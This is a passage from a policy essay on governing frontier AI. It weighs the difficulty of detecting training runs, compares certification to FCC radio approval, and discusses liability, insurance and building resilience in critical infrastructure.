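Koonin's more basic objection is that AI training is hard to detect. Inspectors can find the large plants that nuclear programmes need. Biological weapons are harder to find, though companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. AI is harder still, because training a model with 70 billion parameters on rented computers looks the same from outside as forecasting the weather. Koonin adds that a company that dislikes its regulator can move abroad or publish its models.

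This is a strong case against expecting one country's certificates to control AI worldwide, but a weaker one against requiring certification for sales to Americans. The FCC has never controlled every transmitter in China, but Chinese manufacturers seek its approval because they want American customers. A regulator has similar leverage over developers of hosted AI systems, who need paying customers, bank accounts and data centres.

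Koonin's example is also smaller than the systems the regime targets. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, under 7% of the 10²⁶ threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, which few organisations can spend unnoticed. But better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability, so training will become easier to hide. Radio inspectors can also trace an illegal transmitter by the signal it has to emit, while AI inspectors have no such signal to follow.

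Koonin wants American developers to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, tests and incidents, which a government body could read in confidence, rather than seek approval before release. He would also fund research into how models work internally and seek narrow international agreements, for example on AI systems that design biological weapons. He opposes rules that slow Western developers without slowing others equally. The developers' records would also help a certifier, and a government could collect them now, before laboratories have agreed on their tests.

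### Liability

A legislature could let developers choose their own precautions and hold them liable for the harm they cause. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. The state's attorney general could have sought damages if a developer's failure to take that care caused such harm. A court could decide such a case from evidence of what the developer did and what happened as a result, without needing a unit for measuring AI ability.

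Liability works poorly for the largest harms. A company worth $2 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can pay at most 2% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit reflects only a small part of the risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments buying AI require frontier developers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect their customers, though they too can pay only a limited amount.

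Liability and certification can operate together. The operator of a certified router must still turn it off if it causes harmful interference and the FCC orders them to, so compliance with the limits is not a complete defence. If Heron's certificate protected Alder from lawsuits, Alder would have little reason to fix a danger that the tests had missed.

### Making society harder to harm

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want more attention to resilience, society's ability to withstand misuse and accidents, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. Examples include repairing software flaws and screening DNA orders. Like better filters on aircraft altimeters, these measures protect the potential victim whatever the source of the threat. They would work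 against stolen, foreign or published models, which certification does not handle well.

Koonin also puts resilience ahead of restraint and would start by protecting critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than its operators can guard against the risks. Operators that rely on AI have to worry about failures in their own systems as well as attacks from other people's AI.

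As with better receivers, the people who need protection may have to pay for resilience themselves. A small water utility can't easily afford the new security it needs when an AI company releases a better model. The auction of mobile frequencies is helping to pay for new altimeters, and a levy on frontier developers could similarly help utilities and hospitals pay for security.

Time is a harder constraint. Some aircraft have until 2034 to replace their altimeters, while the time horizon of the best AI models doubles in under four months. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the slow pace of human and organisational change will limit how quickly AI transforms society. If they are right, it will also delay many of the defences they recommend, while an attack may require only one person and a downloaded model.
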